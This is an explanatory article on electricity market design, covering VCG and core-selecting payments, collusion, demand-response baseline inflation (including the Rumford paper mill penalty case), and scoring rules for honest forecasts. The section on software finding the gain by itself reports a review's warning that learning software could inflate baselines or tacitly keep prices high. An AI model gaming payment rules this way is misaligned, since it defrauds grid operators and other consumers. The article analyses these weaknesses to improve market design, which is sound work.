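Let J be the lowest reported cost of meeting the need, J₋K the lowest cost without a group K, and uᵢ supplier i's profit, calculated from its reported cost. For an efficient schedule in which no supplier makes a loss, the core conditions reduce to

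Σᵢ∈K uᵢ ≤ J₋K − J for every group K of suppliers that sell something.

In the core, no group can earn more than the amount total cost would rise if the whole group were missing. VCG sets each agent's earnings to uᵢ = J₋ᵢ − J, where J is the total cost and J₋ᵢ is the total cost without agent i. This meets the condition for each agent but may break it for a group. With both agents at zero, the total cost is 0, and it rises to 100 cents if either or both are missing. The core therefore allows them 100 cents together, but VCG pays them 200.

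*Uncertainty and Autarky* (2026) uses the core to study whether some prosumers would pay less if they broke away and formed their own local market. This section is instead about false reports by agents who stay in the market.

Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, call a mechanism coalition-proof if it prevents two manipulations:

- collusion by a group whose members would all sell nothing if they were honest;
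- the use of several identities by one bidder.

The definition leaves out any group with a member who would sell something by bidding honestly. Karaca and Kamgarpour note that no mechanism can stop all bidders from raising their offers together.

The omission matters even where VCG payments are in the core, as they are in the neighbourhood with suppliers A, B and C. If C raises its offer from 20 to 29 cents, it still sells 2 kWh and receives 60 cents, but A and B each receive 18 cents more and could reward C for the change. If all three offer at just under 30 cents, whether by agreement or because their software has learned to, the bill rises from 260 cents to almost 300.

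### When VCG payments lie in the core

Karaca and colleagues prove that VCG payments are in the core, for any reports and any set of participants, exactly when total cost is supermodular. This means that the saving from adding a supplier never grows when other suppliers join:

J(S without i) − J(S) ≥ J(R without i) − J(R) whenever S is part of R and i belongs to S.

In other words, suppliers must be substitutes for each other, and the two agents in the example are not. When the block is the only other supply, the first agent's 5 kWh at zero cost saves nothing, because the operator still has to buy the whole block. Once the second agent joins, the first agent's 5 kWh saves 100 cents.

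The condition holds when the operator buys one kind of power, line limits don't matter, and no supplier's next kWh costs less than the one before. The block doesn't meet the last requirement, because its first 5 kWh cost 100 cents and the rest are free. If its owner also offered 5 kWh for 50 cents, VCG would pay the colluding agents only 50 cents each, and each would lose 20 cents. A power plant with start-up costs resembles the block, because its first unit of output costs far more than the next.

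Steadily rising costs are not enough to prevent collusion when one product can replace several others. Karaca and colleagues describe an operator that needs either 100 MW each of products B and C, or 100 MW of product A, which can replace both. The only seller of A asks for $500. The two sellers of B ask for $350 and $400, and the two sellers of C ask for $250 and $400. If these offers are honest, A wins and receives $600. If the cheaper sellers of B and C both report zero, they win, receive $400 each and make a combined profit of $200. In the Swiss reserve market, one type of reserve can likewise replace two others at once.

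Power line constraints can also give competing generators a reason to misreport their costs together. Karaca (2020), in *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games*, analyses a network where the lines force generators 1 and 2 to produce equal amounts. If all generators report their true costs, generator 3 supplies all 20 MWh at a cost of $140 and receives $260. If generators 1 and 2 both report zero costs, they supply 10 MWh each at a true cost of $130 each, and VCG pays them $140 each. The operator pays only $20 more, but the true cost of production rises by $120.

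### Why core payments remove these manipulations

A mechanism can instead take its payments directly from the core. A group's total payment then can't exceed what the operator would need to spend to replace the whole group. If none of its members would have sold anything under honest bidding, the operator could replace them by using the schedule that honest bids would have produced. That schedule is the cheapest at true costs, so the payment can't exceed the group's true costs. In the first example, the two agents would receive at most 100 cents for power that costs them 140. In Karaca's network, generators 1 and 2 would each receive $70 and lose $60.

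The same argument limits what any other group can gain, but the limit is much looser. Under core payments, a group can earn at most what it would earn by bidding truthfully as a single agent under VCG. For A, B and C together, that limit is a payment of 300 cents, and they get almost exactly that by all offering at just under 30. *A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange* (2021) proves a similar limit for regions that trade reserves. The core may be empty there, so the mechanism relaxes the core conditions as little as possible, and a group may gain slightly more.

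Locational marginal prices are a special case of core payments. Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that a mechanism selects core payments if and only if it ensures a competitive equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each supplier wants to sell its allotted amount at the given prices, and the operator wants to buy those amounts. The prices may differ between suppliers and need not be proportional to quantity. If the two agents report zero under locational prices, the operator will pay them at most 10 cents per kWh, because above that price it would prefer the block.

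Paying suppliers their reported costs also satisfies the core conditions, since every profit calculated from reported costs is zero. A payment rule that satisfies these conditions therefore doesn't necessarily give suppliers an incentive to report their true costs, and a designer still has to choose among core payments.

### Finding the core payments closest to VCG

Karaca and Kamgarpour choose the payments in two steps:

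1. Find the profits that give suppliers the largest total the core allows.
2. If several sets of profits reach this total, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the VCG profits.

If the two agents' true costs are 30 cents each instead of 70, they win by bidding honestly, at a total cost of 60 cents. VCG would pay them 70 cents each, or 140 in total, although the block costs only 100. The core allows them a total profit of 40 cents, and the division closest to VCG is 20 each, so they receive 50 cents each.

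With many suppliers, the operator can't check every group, so Karaca and colleagues search only for groups with a complaint. Their method starts from VCG profits and adds each supplier's profit to its offer as a fixed charge. If the operator can find a cheaper schedule with these offers, the suppliers in that schedule have a complaint, because they would rather deal with the operator separately. The method adds the core condition for that group, recalculates the profits and searches again. In the example, adding the VCG profits raises the agents' offers to 70 cents each, which makes the block cheaper. The new condition limits the agents' total profit to 40 cents, so their offers rise to only 50 cents each. The block is no longer cheaper, and the search ends.

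Other rules choose different points in the core. *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2021) uses the Shapley value, which credits each bidder with its average contribution over all the orders in which bidders could join. *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2023) uses a fairness principle that gives priority to whoever is worst off.

### How much truthfulness is lost

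When VCG payments lie outside the core, no core rule can be fully truthful. Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that the most an agent can gain by misreporting alone is

uᵢ(VCG) − uᵢ(core),

with both profits calculated for an honest report by that agent. In the last example, this is 40 − 20 = 20 cents. The first agent can gain almost all of it by claiming a cost just under 70 cents, if the second reports 30. It would need to know the other offers to do this safely, because with a claim above 70 it would lose the sale. If both agents try it, the block wins, they earn nothing, and production costs 100 cents instead of 60.

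Of all core rules, the two-step rule minimises the sum of these possible gains, assuming the other agents are honest. It doesn't minimise the largest gain, which may matter more if one firm is much better than the rest at predicting offers.

The protection against false identities is also weaker than the definition suggests. Karaca's proof shows that an owner with several identities can't earn more than it would by using one identity honestly under VCG. But an honest owner may earn less than that under core payments, so false identities can still raise its profit. Suppose the first agent in the example registers as two devices, each supplying 2.5 kWh at a cost of 15 cents. Three registered suppliers now divide the 40 cents of profit equally, so the owner gets 26.7 cents instead of 20, and the second agent's profit falls to 13.3. The schedule and the operator's bill stay the same, but an aggregator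 would have a reason to register as many devices as possible.

### The Swiss reserve market and power-flow tests

Reserves are capacity that the operator pays for in advance so that it can correct sudden gaps between supply and demand. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, buys secondary reserves, which respond within seconds to minutes, and tertiary reserves, which take over after about 15 minutes. A seller may submit several alternative offers, but Swissgrid can accept at most one of them and cannot accept part of an offer. Swissgrid must also keep the chance of a shortage below 0.2 per cent. These rules make it impossible to derive meaningful uniform prices.

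Karaca and colleagues recalculated the payments for one weekly auction in November 2014, in which Swissgrid procured 409 MW of secondary reserves and 214 MW of tertiary reserves. They also tested standard IEEE networks, using the known cost curves as honest offers.

| Total payment | Reported costs | Locational prices | Core, closest to VCG | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes ($) | 7,643 | 10,105 | 10,513 | 10,513 |
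| 14 nodes, tight line limits ($) | 9,715 | 10,361 | 11,220 | 11,432 |
| 30 nodes ($) | 565 | 717 | 746 | 746 |
| 118 nodes ($) | 125,948 | 167,056 | 169,300 | 169,300 |
| Swiss reserves (CHF million) | 2.293 | not available | 2.437 | 2.529 |

In the three networks without binding line limits, VCG payments were already in the core, so the core rule was fully truthful. It cost 1 to 4 per cent more than locational prices. Limiting the two lines out of one node to 10 MW each moved the VCG payments outside the core. Congestion can therefore allow groups, as well as single suppliers, to exploit the payments.

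In the Swiss auction, core payments were CHF 92,000 lower than VCG payments. If the offers had been honest, this difference would also equal the sum of what each plant could gain by misreporting alone under the core rule. But Swissgrid pays winners what they ask, so the offers probably included mark-ups, and the totals don't predict what Switzerland would pay under another rule. The totals show that the conditions that make VCG safe can fail in a real market, but not that any plant colluded.

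The calculation was quick enough for a weekly auction. Finding the VCG payments took 581 seconds, and finding the core payments took 659 seconds, after four rounds of searching for groups that would object to the payments. Checking every possible group among the 28 winners would have taken 68 years.

### Markets with buyers and sellers

Core payments also prevent the operator from running a deficit when both buyers and sellers submit bids. The operator could refuse every trade and end up with zero, so no core outcome can leave it with less. Karaca tested this on a small network with three sellers and one buyer.

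| Dollars | Reported values | Locational prices | Core, closest to VCG | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's balance | 48.3 | 2.8 | 0 | −34.8 |
| Buyer's largest possible gain from misreporting | 48.3 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 0 |

This buyer is better off under the core rule than under locational prices, but the sellers together earn $4.1 less. As the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies, the core rule can't match VCG's incentives for truthful bidding.

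VCG is especially vulnerable in such markets. Karaca proves that total cost can't be supermodular in an exchange where any trade takes place. One concern is that an owner can trade with herself. Suppose the grid sells power at 30 cents per kWh and buys it at 8, and a household has two meters registered as separate agents. One meter claims to need 1 kWh urgently, and the other offers 1 kWh at no cost. VCG charges the first meter 8 cents, which the grid would have paid for the power, and pays the second meter 30 cents, the cost of the import it replaces. The household earns 22 cents for every kWh it sends from one meter to the other, minus the value of any power lost on the way.

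*Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing* uses "coalition-proof" differently, to mean that prosumers can't gain by merging or splitting their trades. This requires payments proportional to the energy traded, so ten small registrations earn the same as one large one for the same total energy. The design balances its budget but gives up VCG's dominant-strategy truthfulness. In a simulation of 1,000 agents with data from the Paris region, it produced gains of about 40 per cent compared with trading only with the grid. The model assumes that prosumers take prices as given, so the simulation doesn't test whether a large aggregator could influence prices.

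## Paying for reduced consumption when the baseline can be inflated

A meter shows how much power a battery has sold, but no meter can show how much a household would have used if nobody had asked it to cut back. Demand response depends on that second quantity. When power is short, the operator pays customers to consume less, and it calculates the reduction as

baseline − metered consumption,

where the baseline is an estimate of what the customer would have consumed without the request. A customer can raise this payment by using less during the event, or by making the baseline higher beforehand.

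### How operators estimate a baseline

The baseline is usually an average of the customer's consumption on recent days. *All about that baseline* (Grimwood, 2026) describes the default rule in Britain's wholesale and balancing markets, where a site's weekday baseline is its average use at the same time of day over the last ten eligible weekdays. The rule excludes days when the customer was already cutting back, since those would lower the average.

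An average of past days predicts use poorly on an unusually cold evening. Some operators therefore add a same-day adjustment, which raises or lowers the baseline according to the customer's use in the hours before the event. Others compare participants with a control group of similar customers who received no request, and some let customers or their aggregators report their own baselines.

### What it costs to raise a ten-day average

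Suppose a home uses 1 kWh more than it needs at 7 pm on each of the ten baseline days, at 25 pence per kWh. This costs £2.50 and raises its baseline by 1 kWh. The operator then calls an event at 7 pm and pays £3 for each kWh cut below the baseline. The home goes back to its normal use, appears to have cut 1 kWh, and makes a profit of 50 pence. The operator has paid for a reduction that didn't happen, and the home has added 10 kWh to demand at the busiest time of day.

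More generally, let n be the number of days in the average, p the cost of an extra kWh, q the payment per kWh, and K the number of events before the baseline changes. A home that adds x kWh on every baseline day makes a profit of

(Kq − np)x.

The baseline average excludes event days, so the home earns another £3 from a second event the next evening at no further cost. The profit is also proportional to x, so if inflating the baseline is profitable, a home earns the most by inflating it as far as its wiring and appliances allow.

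In this example the extra power is wasted, but a home battery can charge at 7 pm instead of later that night. Ignoring battery losses, the only cost is then the difference between the prices at those two times.

| Pence | Extra power wasted | Battery, night power 15p cheaper | Battery, one price all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten days | 250 | 150 | 0 |
| Payment for one event | 300 | 300 | 300 |
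| Profit | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Chance of an event needed to break even | 83% | 50% | none |

Averaging the baseline over more days would deter the wasteful version. With 20 baseline days, the extra power costs £5, which the payment for a single event no longer covers. The battery owner on a flat tariff would still profit.

Same-day adjustment makes inflating the baseline cheaper. If the operator adds a household's average excess over the three hours before the event, the household needs only 3 kWh of extra use, costing 75 pence, and it can wait until the operator has announced the event. Customers in Britain exploited such an adjustment in the first version of the Demand Flexibility Service, through which the National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays households to cut back. Grimwood reports that some customers earned tens or even hundreds of pounds per event by using more power in the hours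 before it, and explained the method on internet forums. NESO removed the adjustment but kept the ten-day average, which households can still inflate, though more slowly.

An aggregator can be paid for a reduction even if nobody changes their consumption. Suppose 100 homes each have a baseline of 1 kWh, and during an event half of them will use 0.6 kWh and half 1.4 kWh for reasons unrelated to it. The total reduction is zero, but an aggregator that can predict which homes will use less, and enters only those 50, collects £60 for 20 kWh. Elizabeth Allkins, a consultant and former director at the supplier Ovo, warned Grimwood about this kind of selection. She also said that in trials the method was largely accurate across hundreds of customers, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. Errors from selection and inflation don't offset each other, because both increase the measured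 reduction.

### The paper mills

The best-documented case of baseline inflation involves a paper mill in Rumford, Maine. The mill used about 95 MW at full operation, mostly from its own generator. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how the mill's adviser, Competitive Energy Services, enrolled it in a demand-response programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator.

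The programme set a new customer's baseline from its first five business days. On those days in July 2007, the mill turned down its generator shortly before 7 am and bought 30 to 45 MW from the grid until 6 pm, when its purchases fell back to 5 to 10 MW. Its managers expected the extra power to cost about $120,000. Then the generator returned to normal, and the mill's ordinary purchases looked like a large reduction. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day. At that rate, the mill would recover the cost of the extra power on the fourth day.

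The mill's high baseline hardly moved, because the programme left out of the average any day on which it had accepted an offer from the customer. Including those days would have lowered the baseline. Until early February 2008, the mill, or its adviser on its behalf, offered a reduction on almost every working day at the minimum price of $50 per MWh. This was below the market price, so the operator almost always accepted. The low offer did not reduce the mill's payment, because the programme paid the same price for all accepted offers.

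FERC found that the mill never changed its routine to provide a reduction. It fined the adviser $7.5 million and ordered it to repay $166,841, its 5 per cent share of the revenue, which implies total payments of about $3.3 million. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) also reports fines of $1.25 million for Richard Silkman, the adviser's managing member, and $5 million for a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), Rumford had already agreed in a settlement to pay a $10 million penalty and give up $2.84 million in profits, but FERC accepted about $3.04 million in all because the company was bankrupt.

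Someone speaking for the accused complained to the Press Herald that they had no fair hearing and no chance to cross-examine witnesses. The newspaper also reports that FERC ended the programme after finding its design flawed.

FERC had emails, sworn testimony and five-minute meter readings from a single large site, and still took six years to reach a penalty. It would be much harder to prove that a household used an extra kWh at 7 pm to inflate its baseline, because it might have had guests.

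### Baselines that traders choose themselves

Since November 2024, British aggregators have been able to register as virtual trading parties, which sell customers' reductions in consumption on the wholesale market without being the customers' electricity supplier. They may nominate baselines using their own methods, without prior approval. A spokesperson for Enel X, which proposed the arrangement, told Grimwood that most traders seem to use their own methods, and that doing so is convenient even for those who do not intend to cheat.

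Enel X illustrates a generous baseline with an electric car plugged in at 5:30 pm. If the charger draws 7 kW and the car needs two hours of charging, an aggregator that prevents it from charging that night truly reduces consumption by 14 kWh. An aggregator that claims to have held back the charger for all 14 hours until 7:30 am would report 98 kWh. Enel X had heard people suggest this approach but did not know whether anyone used it.

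The newest dispute concerns Axle Energy. An unnamed industry source gave Grimwood an analysis of the first two weeks of July 2026, in which the baselines for Axle's sites totalled more than 35.6 GWh and their metered consumption was 11.8 GWh. On these figures, Axle sold about twice as much reduction as its sites consumed. At two other companies, Ohme and Zenobe, metered consumption was only slightly below the baseline. Axle replied that some of its sites have their own generation and storage, which reduces what they draw from the grid. That could explain the low meter readings, but it would not show that the sites had reduced anything. As at Rumford, that depends on whether the equipment would have run anyway.

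The compensation rules give traders another reason to inflate their baselines. When a home cuts back, its supplier is left with power that it bought and can't sell. The supplier can claim the cost from a fund that all suppliers pay into, so the trader doesn't bear it. Monthly claims rose from about £670,000 in September 2025 to almost £5.6 million in February 2026. Axle traced most of the increase to large gas generators, which a rule change in August 2026 excluded, and one supplier accounted for more than three-quarters of the claims over the period, so the rise isn't evidence of inflated baselines.

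Elexon, the company that administers the market's settlement rules, requires nominated baselines to follow "good industry practice". It gained the power to investigate virtual trading parties in February 2026 and plans to audit them. In serious cases it can seek to have a trader's permission withdrawn. Alastair Martin, founder of the aggregator Flexitricity, wants Elexon to publish guidance on what it would treat as a breach. He accepts that traders would then operate at the limit of what is allowed, but prefers this to a market in which the boldest traders discover that limit for themselves.

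The default average also has the same weakness that Rumford exploited. In the wholesale market, a trader with a willing partner could remove chosen days from future baselines by arranging trivial reductions on those days. Allkins told Grimwood that nothing prevents this.

### Software that finds the gain by itself

Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, examined these risks in an independent review, *The Grid We Need Now*, which the government published on 8 September 2026. 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, describes the review's warning about the Demand Flexibility Service. If NESO usually calls events at 7 pm, software could run heat pumps or charge batteries at that hour on earlier days to raise the baseline. According to the review, people already manipulate the market, but AI could do it quickly, continuously and on a large scale,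 and regulators who wait for the problem to appear may be too late.

A single home's profit of 50 pence is hardly worth ten evenings of a person's attention, but for software that controls 100,000 batteries, inflating each baseline by the same 1 kWh would bring in £300,000 per event. Even if nobody programs it to cheat, software that learns by trial and error to maximise its owner's income could start charging at 7 pm because higher payments follow. Fines based on intent, like those at Rumford, are poorly suited to such cases.

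It is harder to establish how often software already inflates baselines. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) lists the evidence gathered for the review: more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 expert interviews. Consultation on this scale can identify a plausible risk but can't measure how many baselines software has inflated. The British households who exploited the same-day adjustment did so themselves, not through software.

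The review calls for the Competition and Markets Authority to monitor market algorithms with the energy regulator, Ofgem, partly because independent agents might also learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Its other recommendations go well beyond baselines and include a national centre for testing AI tools and a move to running the grid on continuous risk assessments by 2035, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). The government plans to respond mainly through an "AI for Clean Energy Strategy", according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), which invited evidence until 6 November.

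Monitoring would help an operator to notice inflated baselines. A different payment rule might remove the reason to inflate them.

### Reporting the baseline in two stages

Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022), in *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, let customers report their own baselines and try to make honesty pay. Earlier schemes of this kind assumed that customers know a day ahead exactly what they will need. Here they report twice:

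1. A day ahead, customer i reports the probabilities of its possible types. A type consists of a baseline and the cost to the customer of consuming less than that.
2. The operator schedules a generator and fixes a rule for how much each customer will cut, given the shortage and everyone's types. It chooses both to minimise expected total cost, which includes generation, reserve power and the customers' own costs of cutting back. Call the minimum W*.
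3. On the day, each customer learns its actual type and reports it. The rule determines its cut, and the customer must consume exactly its reported baseline minus that cut. The operator checks this on the meter.

The payment also has two parts. The first is the VCG payment, calculated from the day-ahead reports:

W*₋ᵢ − (W* − E[cᵢ]),

where W*₋ᵢ is the lowest expected cost if customer i were absent, and E[cᵢ] is the customer's expected cost of cutting back. The second part corrects for what happened on the day:

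cᵢ − E[cᵢ] − J,

where cᵢ is the cost that follows from the type it reported that day, and J is a penalty that is normally zero. Together they come to

W*₋ᵢ − W* + cᵢ − J.

An honest customer therefore gets back its actual cost every day, plus a fixed amount equal to its expected contribution to the system.

Without the penalty, customers could claim a high cost every day and have it reimbursed. The operator prevents this by comparing each customer's daily reports with the probabilities the customer gave at the start. If a customer said it would need 2 kWh on half of days and 4 kWh on the other half, about half its reports should be 4 kWh. The operator also tests whether the customer's reports are linked to those of other customers, because a customer could match the overall frequencies but strategically choose the days on which it reports 4 kWh.

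A customer that has to pass both tests can't gain on average by exaggerating on the day. It could still give false probabilities at the start and then report in line with them, but by the VCG argument it wouldn't gain from this either, because the operator minimises the true total cost only if it has the true probabilities. Satchidanandan and colleagues conclude that honesty maximises a customer's long-run average utility whatever the others do, as long as the others avoid strategies that could cost them unlimited amounts on average.

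### How many events the tests need

The tests must tolerate some bad luck, so the permitted deviation after l days is at least

√(ln(2l^(1+γ)) / 2l),

where γ is any positive number. With γ = 1, an honest customer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaching this limit for a given type on day 100. But the limit is then 22 percentage points, so a customer who promised to report 4 kWh half the time could do so 70 per cent of the time without a penalty. After 1,000 days the limit is still 8.5 points. The theorem concerns an infinite series of days, and a household that faces a dozen events a year would not reach 1,000 in its lifetime.

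The penalty has to grow faster than the number of days, so that it exceeds everything a customer could have gained from lying. If it starts at £1 and grows with the square of the number of days, it reaches £10,000 on day 100 and £1 million on day 1,000, and few households would sign a contract with penalties that large.

The model also assumes that customers' needs are independent. But cold weather raises the demand of every heat pump at once, and honest customers whose needs rise and fall together would eventually fail the second test. Finally, Satchidanandan and colleagues treat each hour separately to keep the model simple, so it leaves out customers who shift consumption between hours, such as by charging a battery at 7 pm instead of midnight.

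### What the operator compares the customer with

The term W*₋ᵢ is also ambiguous, because "absent" can mean two things. Suppose extra power costs the operator £3 per kWh during a shortage, and a home that normally uses 2 kWh can cut 1 kWh at a personal cost of £1.

If a home would have drawn its normal 2 kWh without participating, its participation saves the operator £3, and the VCG formula pays the home £3. But the operator knows the 2 kWh baseline only from the home's report. If the home consistently claims a baseline of 3 kWh and offers to cut 2, it still consumes 1 kWh, but its payment rises to £6. Its day-ahead and real-time reports agree, so neither test detects the lie.

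If removing the home also removes its demand, W*₋ᵢ depends only on the other customers' reports, as the proof of honesty requires. The home then pays £3 for the 1 kWh it uses, whatever baseline it claims, so it gains nothing by inflating the baseline. But the payment is now a charge for consumption instead of a credit for cutting back. The proof that honest customers never lose by taking part no longer applies, because it assumes that W*₋ᵢ is at least as large as W*, and here it is smaller.

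The simulation in *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* doesn't test baseline inflation, because its cost formula contains no baselines. It compares the mechanism with a fixed rebate for 10,000 customers over 1,000 days and reports that total cost is almost three times as high under the rebate. The cost is higher because the rebate is the same every day, however large the shortage. If the operator adjusted the rebate to each day's shortage, the simulated customers would cut their consumption by the same amounts as under the mechanism.

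The operator can pay a credit without rewarding inflated baselines only if it measures the reduction against a quantity that the customer's reports and past consumption can't affect. It can base this quantity on data from other customers or sell it to the customer in advance.

### Control groups and subscriptions

The operator can use a control group to set the baseline. For example, it enrols 1,000 homes, randomly chooses 100 to receive no request to reduce consumption, and uses their average consumption as the baseline for the other 900. A home gains nothing by using more at 7 pm on earlier days. Its use on the day affects the baseline only if it is in the control group, where it counts for one hundredth of the average. Cold weather affects both groups alike, so the method needs no same-day adjustment.

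The operator gives up the reductions that the 100 homes in the control group could have made, and it learns only the average reduction. If it pays each home the difference between the control group's average consumption and the home's own, a household in a small flat is paid even if it doesn't reduce its consumption, and large households have little reason to enrol. The method therefore suits payments to an aggregator better than payments to individual homes.

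But an aggregator that controls both groups can manipulate the comparison. Making each of the 100 control homes use 1 kWh more during the event costs £25 at 25 pence per kWh. This raises the baseline of the other 900 homes by 1 kWh each, which brings in £2,700. To prevent this, the operator would have to draw the control group from homes that the aggregator doesn't control, or keep the aggregator from knowing which homes are in it.

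Under subscribed consumption, a home buys its baseline in advance, so nobody has to estimate it. Suppose a home buys 2 kWh for 7 pm. If it uses only 1 kWh during an event, it sells the other back at £3, and if it uses 3 kWh, it pays £3 for the extra one. A home can still subscribe to power that it doesn't need, so the subscription price has to reflect what the power may be worth later. If an event with a price of £3 occurs on one day in 20, and power is worth 20 pence on the other days, a subscribed kWh is worth 34 pence on average. At a subscription price of 34 pence, nobody expects to gain by subscribing to too much. At the ordinary rate of 25 pence, each unneeded kWh earns an average profit of 9 pence, so homes again have an incentive to inflate their baselines.

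The operator can set that price without knowing anything about an individual home, and the method works with a single event. But the home takes on more risk. If guests arrive on the evening of a shortage, each extra kWh costs £3, whereas under ordinary demand response the home would only miss out on a reward. How much the home should subscribe therefore depends on how well the household, or its software, can predict the home's consumption.

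## Getting honest forecasts and day-ahead reports

A home that buys power in advance has to predict its consumption, and an operator that schedules power plants a day ahead relies on many such predictions. But even an agent that can predict its consumption perfectly may profit from misreporting it, because a false report that costs it money in one market can earn it more in another.

### A lie that pays in the second market

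Suppose day-ahead power costs €50 per MWh. In real time the first 8 MWh also cost €50 each, and anything beyond that costs €80. Participants who use more than they bought pay the real-time price for the difference, and the generators that supply it receive that price. One participant is a prosumer that owns 6 of the 8 cheap MWh, such as an aggregator with 1,200 home batteries that can each supply 5 kWh. The other participants will together be 8 MWh short.

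If the prosumer reports honestly, the real-time price is €50/MWh and its batteries only cover their costs. If it reports 2 MWh less than it needs, the operator has to find 10 MWh in real time and the price rises to €80/MWh. The prosumer earns €180 more on its 6 MWh and pays €60 more for the 2 MWh it failed to buy earlier, so it gains €120. The others pay €240 more for their 8 MWh. Of this, €120 goes to the prosumer and €60 goes to whoever owns the other 2 cheap MWh. The remaining €60 is wasted, because 2 MWh that could have cost €50/MWh now cost €80/MWh.

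The lie is a gamble if the prosumer doesn't know how short the others will be.

| Others' imbalance (MWh) | Price if honest (€) | Price after the lie (€) | Prosumer's gain (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | −60 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the prosumer gains €20 on average. A consumer with the same demand and no generation would never gain here.

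### Consumers, prosumers and market size

A pure consumer can still profit from under-reporting its demand if doing so lowers the day-ahead price. Koumpis and colleagues prove that this gain is at most K/√n on average in a market with n consumers, the same rate as in Azevedo and Budish's auctions. K is larger for bigger consumers and for markets with bigger jumps in cost from one power plant to the next. Under-reporting lowers the price only if it takes total reported demand below one of these jumps, which a single consumer is less likely to do when many others' needs vary independently. The proof assumes that real-time power costs at least as much as day-ahead power on average.

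The jumps are often small in practice. Koumpis and colleagues cite research that gas plants set the European day-ahead price about 80 per cent of the time, and these plants have similar costs. In their simulations, a consumer could make a small profit in the smallest markets, but no profit in markets with 50 participants.

A prosumer's gain comes from a jump in the real-time supply curve, which doesn't disappear when more buyers join the day-ahead market. The paper derives a minimum gain of

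d(wq − β)

for a prosumer that leaves its whole demand d out of its report. Here w is the extra profit on its generation if the price reaches the next step, q is the chance of reaching that step per MWh left out, and β is the highest real-time price it expects to pay. If the prosumer in the example needs only 2 MWh, then w is €180, q is 0.5 and β is €80, so the formula guarantees €20. The actual gain is €120, since the formula ignores the €100 that the prosumer saves in the day-ahead market.

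The formula guarantees a gain from lying only when wq exceeds β. The theorem therefore shows that a prosumer with a lasting reason to lie can exist in a market of any size, but many prosumers may have no such reason. The theorem also assumes that q stays fixed as the market grows. If more participants made the total imbalance harder to predict, q would fall, as the corresponding chance does for consumers. In the simulations, where the real-time market stayed the same, the prosumer's best gain settled at about $50 an hour, with the prosumer reporting roughly 89 per cent of its true demand.

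### The gap in European data

Koumpis and colleagues think prosumers already do this. They compared day-ahead purchases with actual consumption over one recent year in each of three European countries. Purchases fell short of consumption in all three. The gap was widest overnight and in the evening, and almost disappeared around midday.

They argue that forecasting errors can't explain the gap, because it is one-sided and persists over long periods and through changes in weather and market conditions. This rules out random errors, but leaves several innocent explanations. European buyers can adjust their purchases in an intraday market, which opens after the day-ahead market and isn't in the model. A supplier with a long-term contract for part of its power doesn't need to buy that part in the day-ahead auction. Forecasts can also be consistently too low.

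In theory, a strategic gap should be larger for firms that own real-time generation than for firms that only buy, and larger in hours when the imbalance is likely to be near a jump in cost. Checking for these differences would be a sharper test, but it can't be done with national totals.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

One way to get honest forecasts is to pay for them according to what happens later. Suppose an agent must report the chance q that the real-time price will exceed €50. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let the agent pay a penalty of 100(q − y)² euros. If the agent believes the chance is p, its average penalty is

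100[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent does best by reporting q = p. The agent does worse with any other report, which makes the rule strictly proper. This rule is called the quadratic score, or Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

A penalty proportional to the error gives agents a reason to exaggerate. The table gives the average penalties for an agent who believes the chance is 70 per cent.

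| Reported chance | Quadratic penalty (€) | Proportional penalty (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 21 | 42 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 |

A scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for an agent with no other stake in its report. Suppose shifting the reported probability by Δ earns the agent an extra €180Δ but costs it a quadratic penalty of kΔ². Its most profitable shift is Δ = 180/(2k), for a net gain of 180²/(4k). With k at €900, it would shift the probability by 0.1 and gain €9. Doubling k halves both the shift and the gain, but no finite k eliminates them.

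### Charging for a worse market forecast

The day-ahead operator in Koumpis and colleagues' design can't score individual households or suppliers this way, because it doesn't see their meter readings. It sees everyone's reports and, after delivery, total consumption. The design therefore adds a charge based on a participant's effect on the market's forecast:

1. Estimate from past data how likely the real-time imbalance is to reach each step of the supply curve, given everyone's reports.
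2. Repeat the estimate without participant i's report, after reducing total consumption by a share of 1/n.
3. Score both estimates against a target in which the imbalance never leaves the cheapest step.
4. If the estimate with participant i scores worse, charge it the difference.
5. Subtract the charge that an honest participant of average size would expect to pay.

The operator announces the rule in advance and leaves the schedule and the uniform price unchanged. Any net revenue goes into an account for the benefit of network users.

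According to the paper's main theorem, a participant can then gain at most K/√n + w²/2μ by under-reporting, where μ sets the strength of the charge. With several steps, w² is the sum of the squared profits. For the quadratic score, μ is 2k, so the second term is w²/4k, as in the previous example.

The proof wrongly assumes that the charge always grows with the lie. Step 4 charges nothing until a participant's report makes the forecast worse than leaving that participant out would. Suppose ten participants consume 100 MWh, and one of them, an aggregator, consumes 30. When the operator leaves out the aggregator, it removes 30 MWh of reports but only 10 MWh of consumption, so the others' reports seem 20 MWh too low. The aggregator can therefore under-report by 15 MWh and still appear to improve the forecast. Koumpis and colleagues say that their approximation works better when participants have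 similar demands, but a large aggregator is also the participant most likely to own enough generation to profit from the lie. The theorem also doesn't cover over-reporting.

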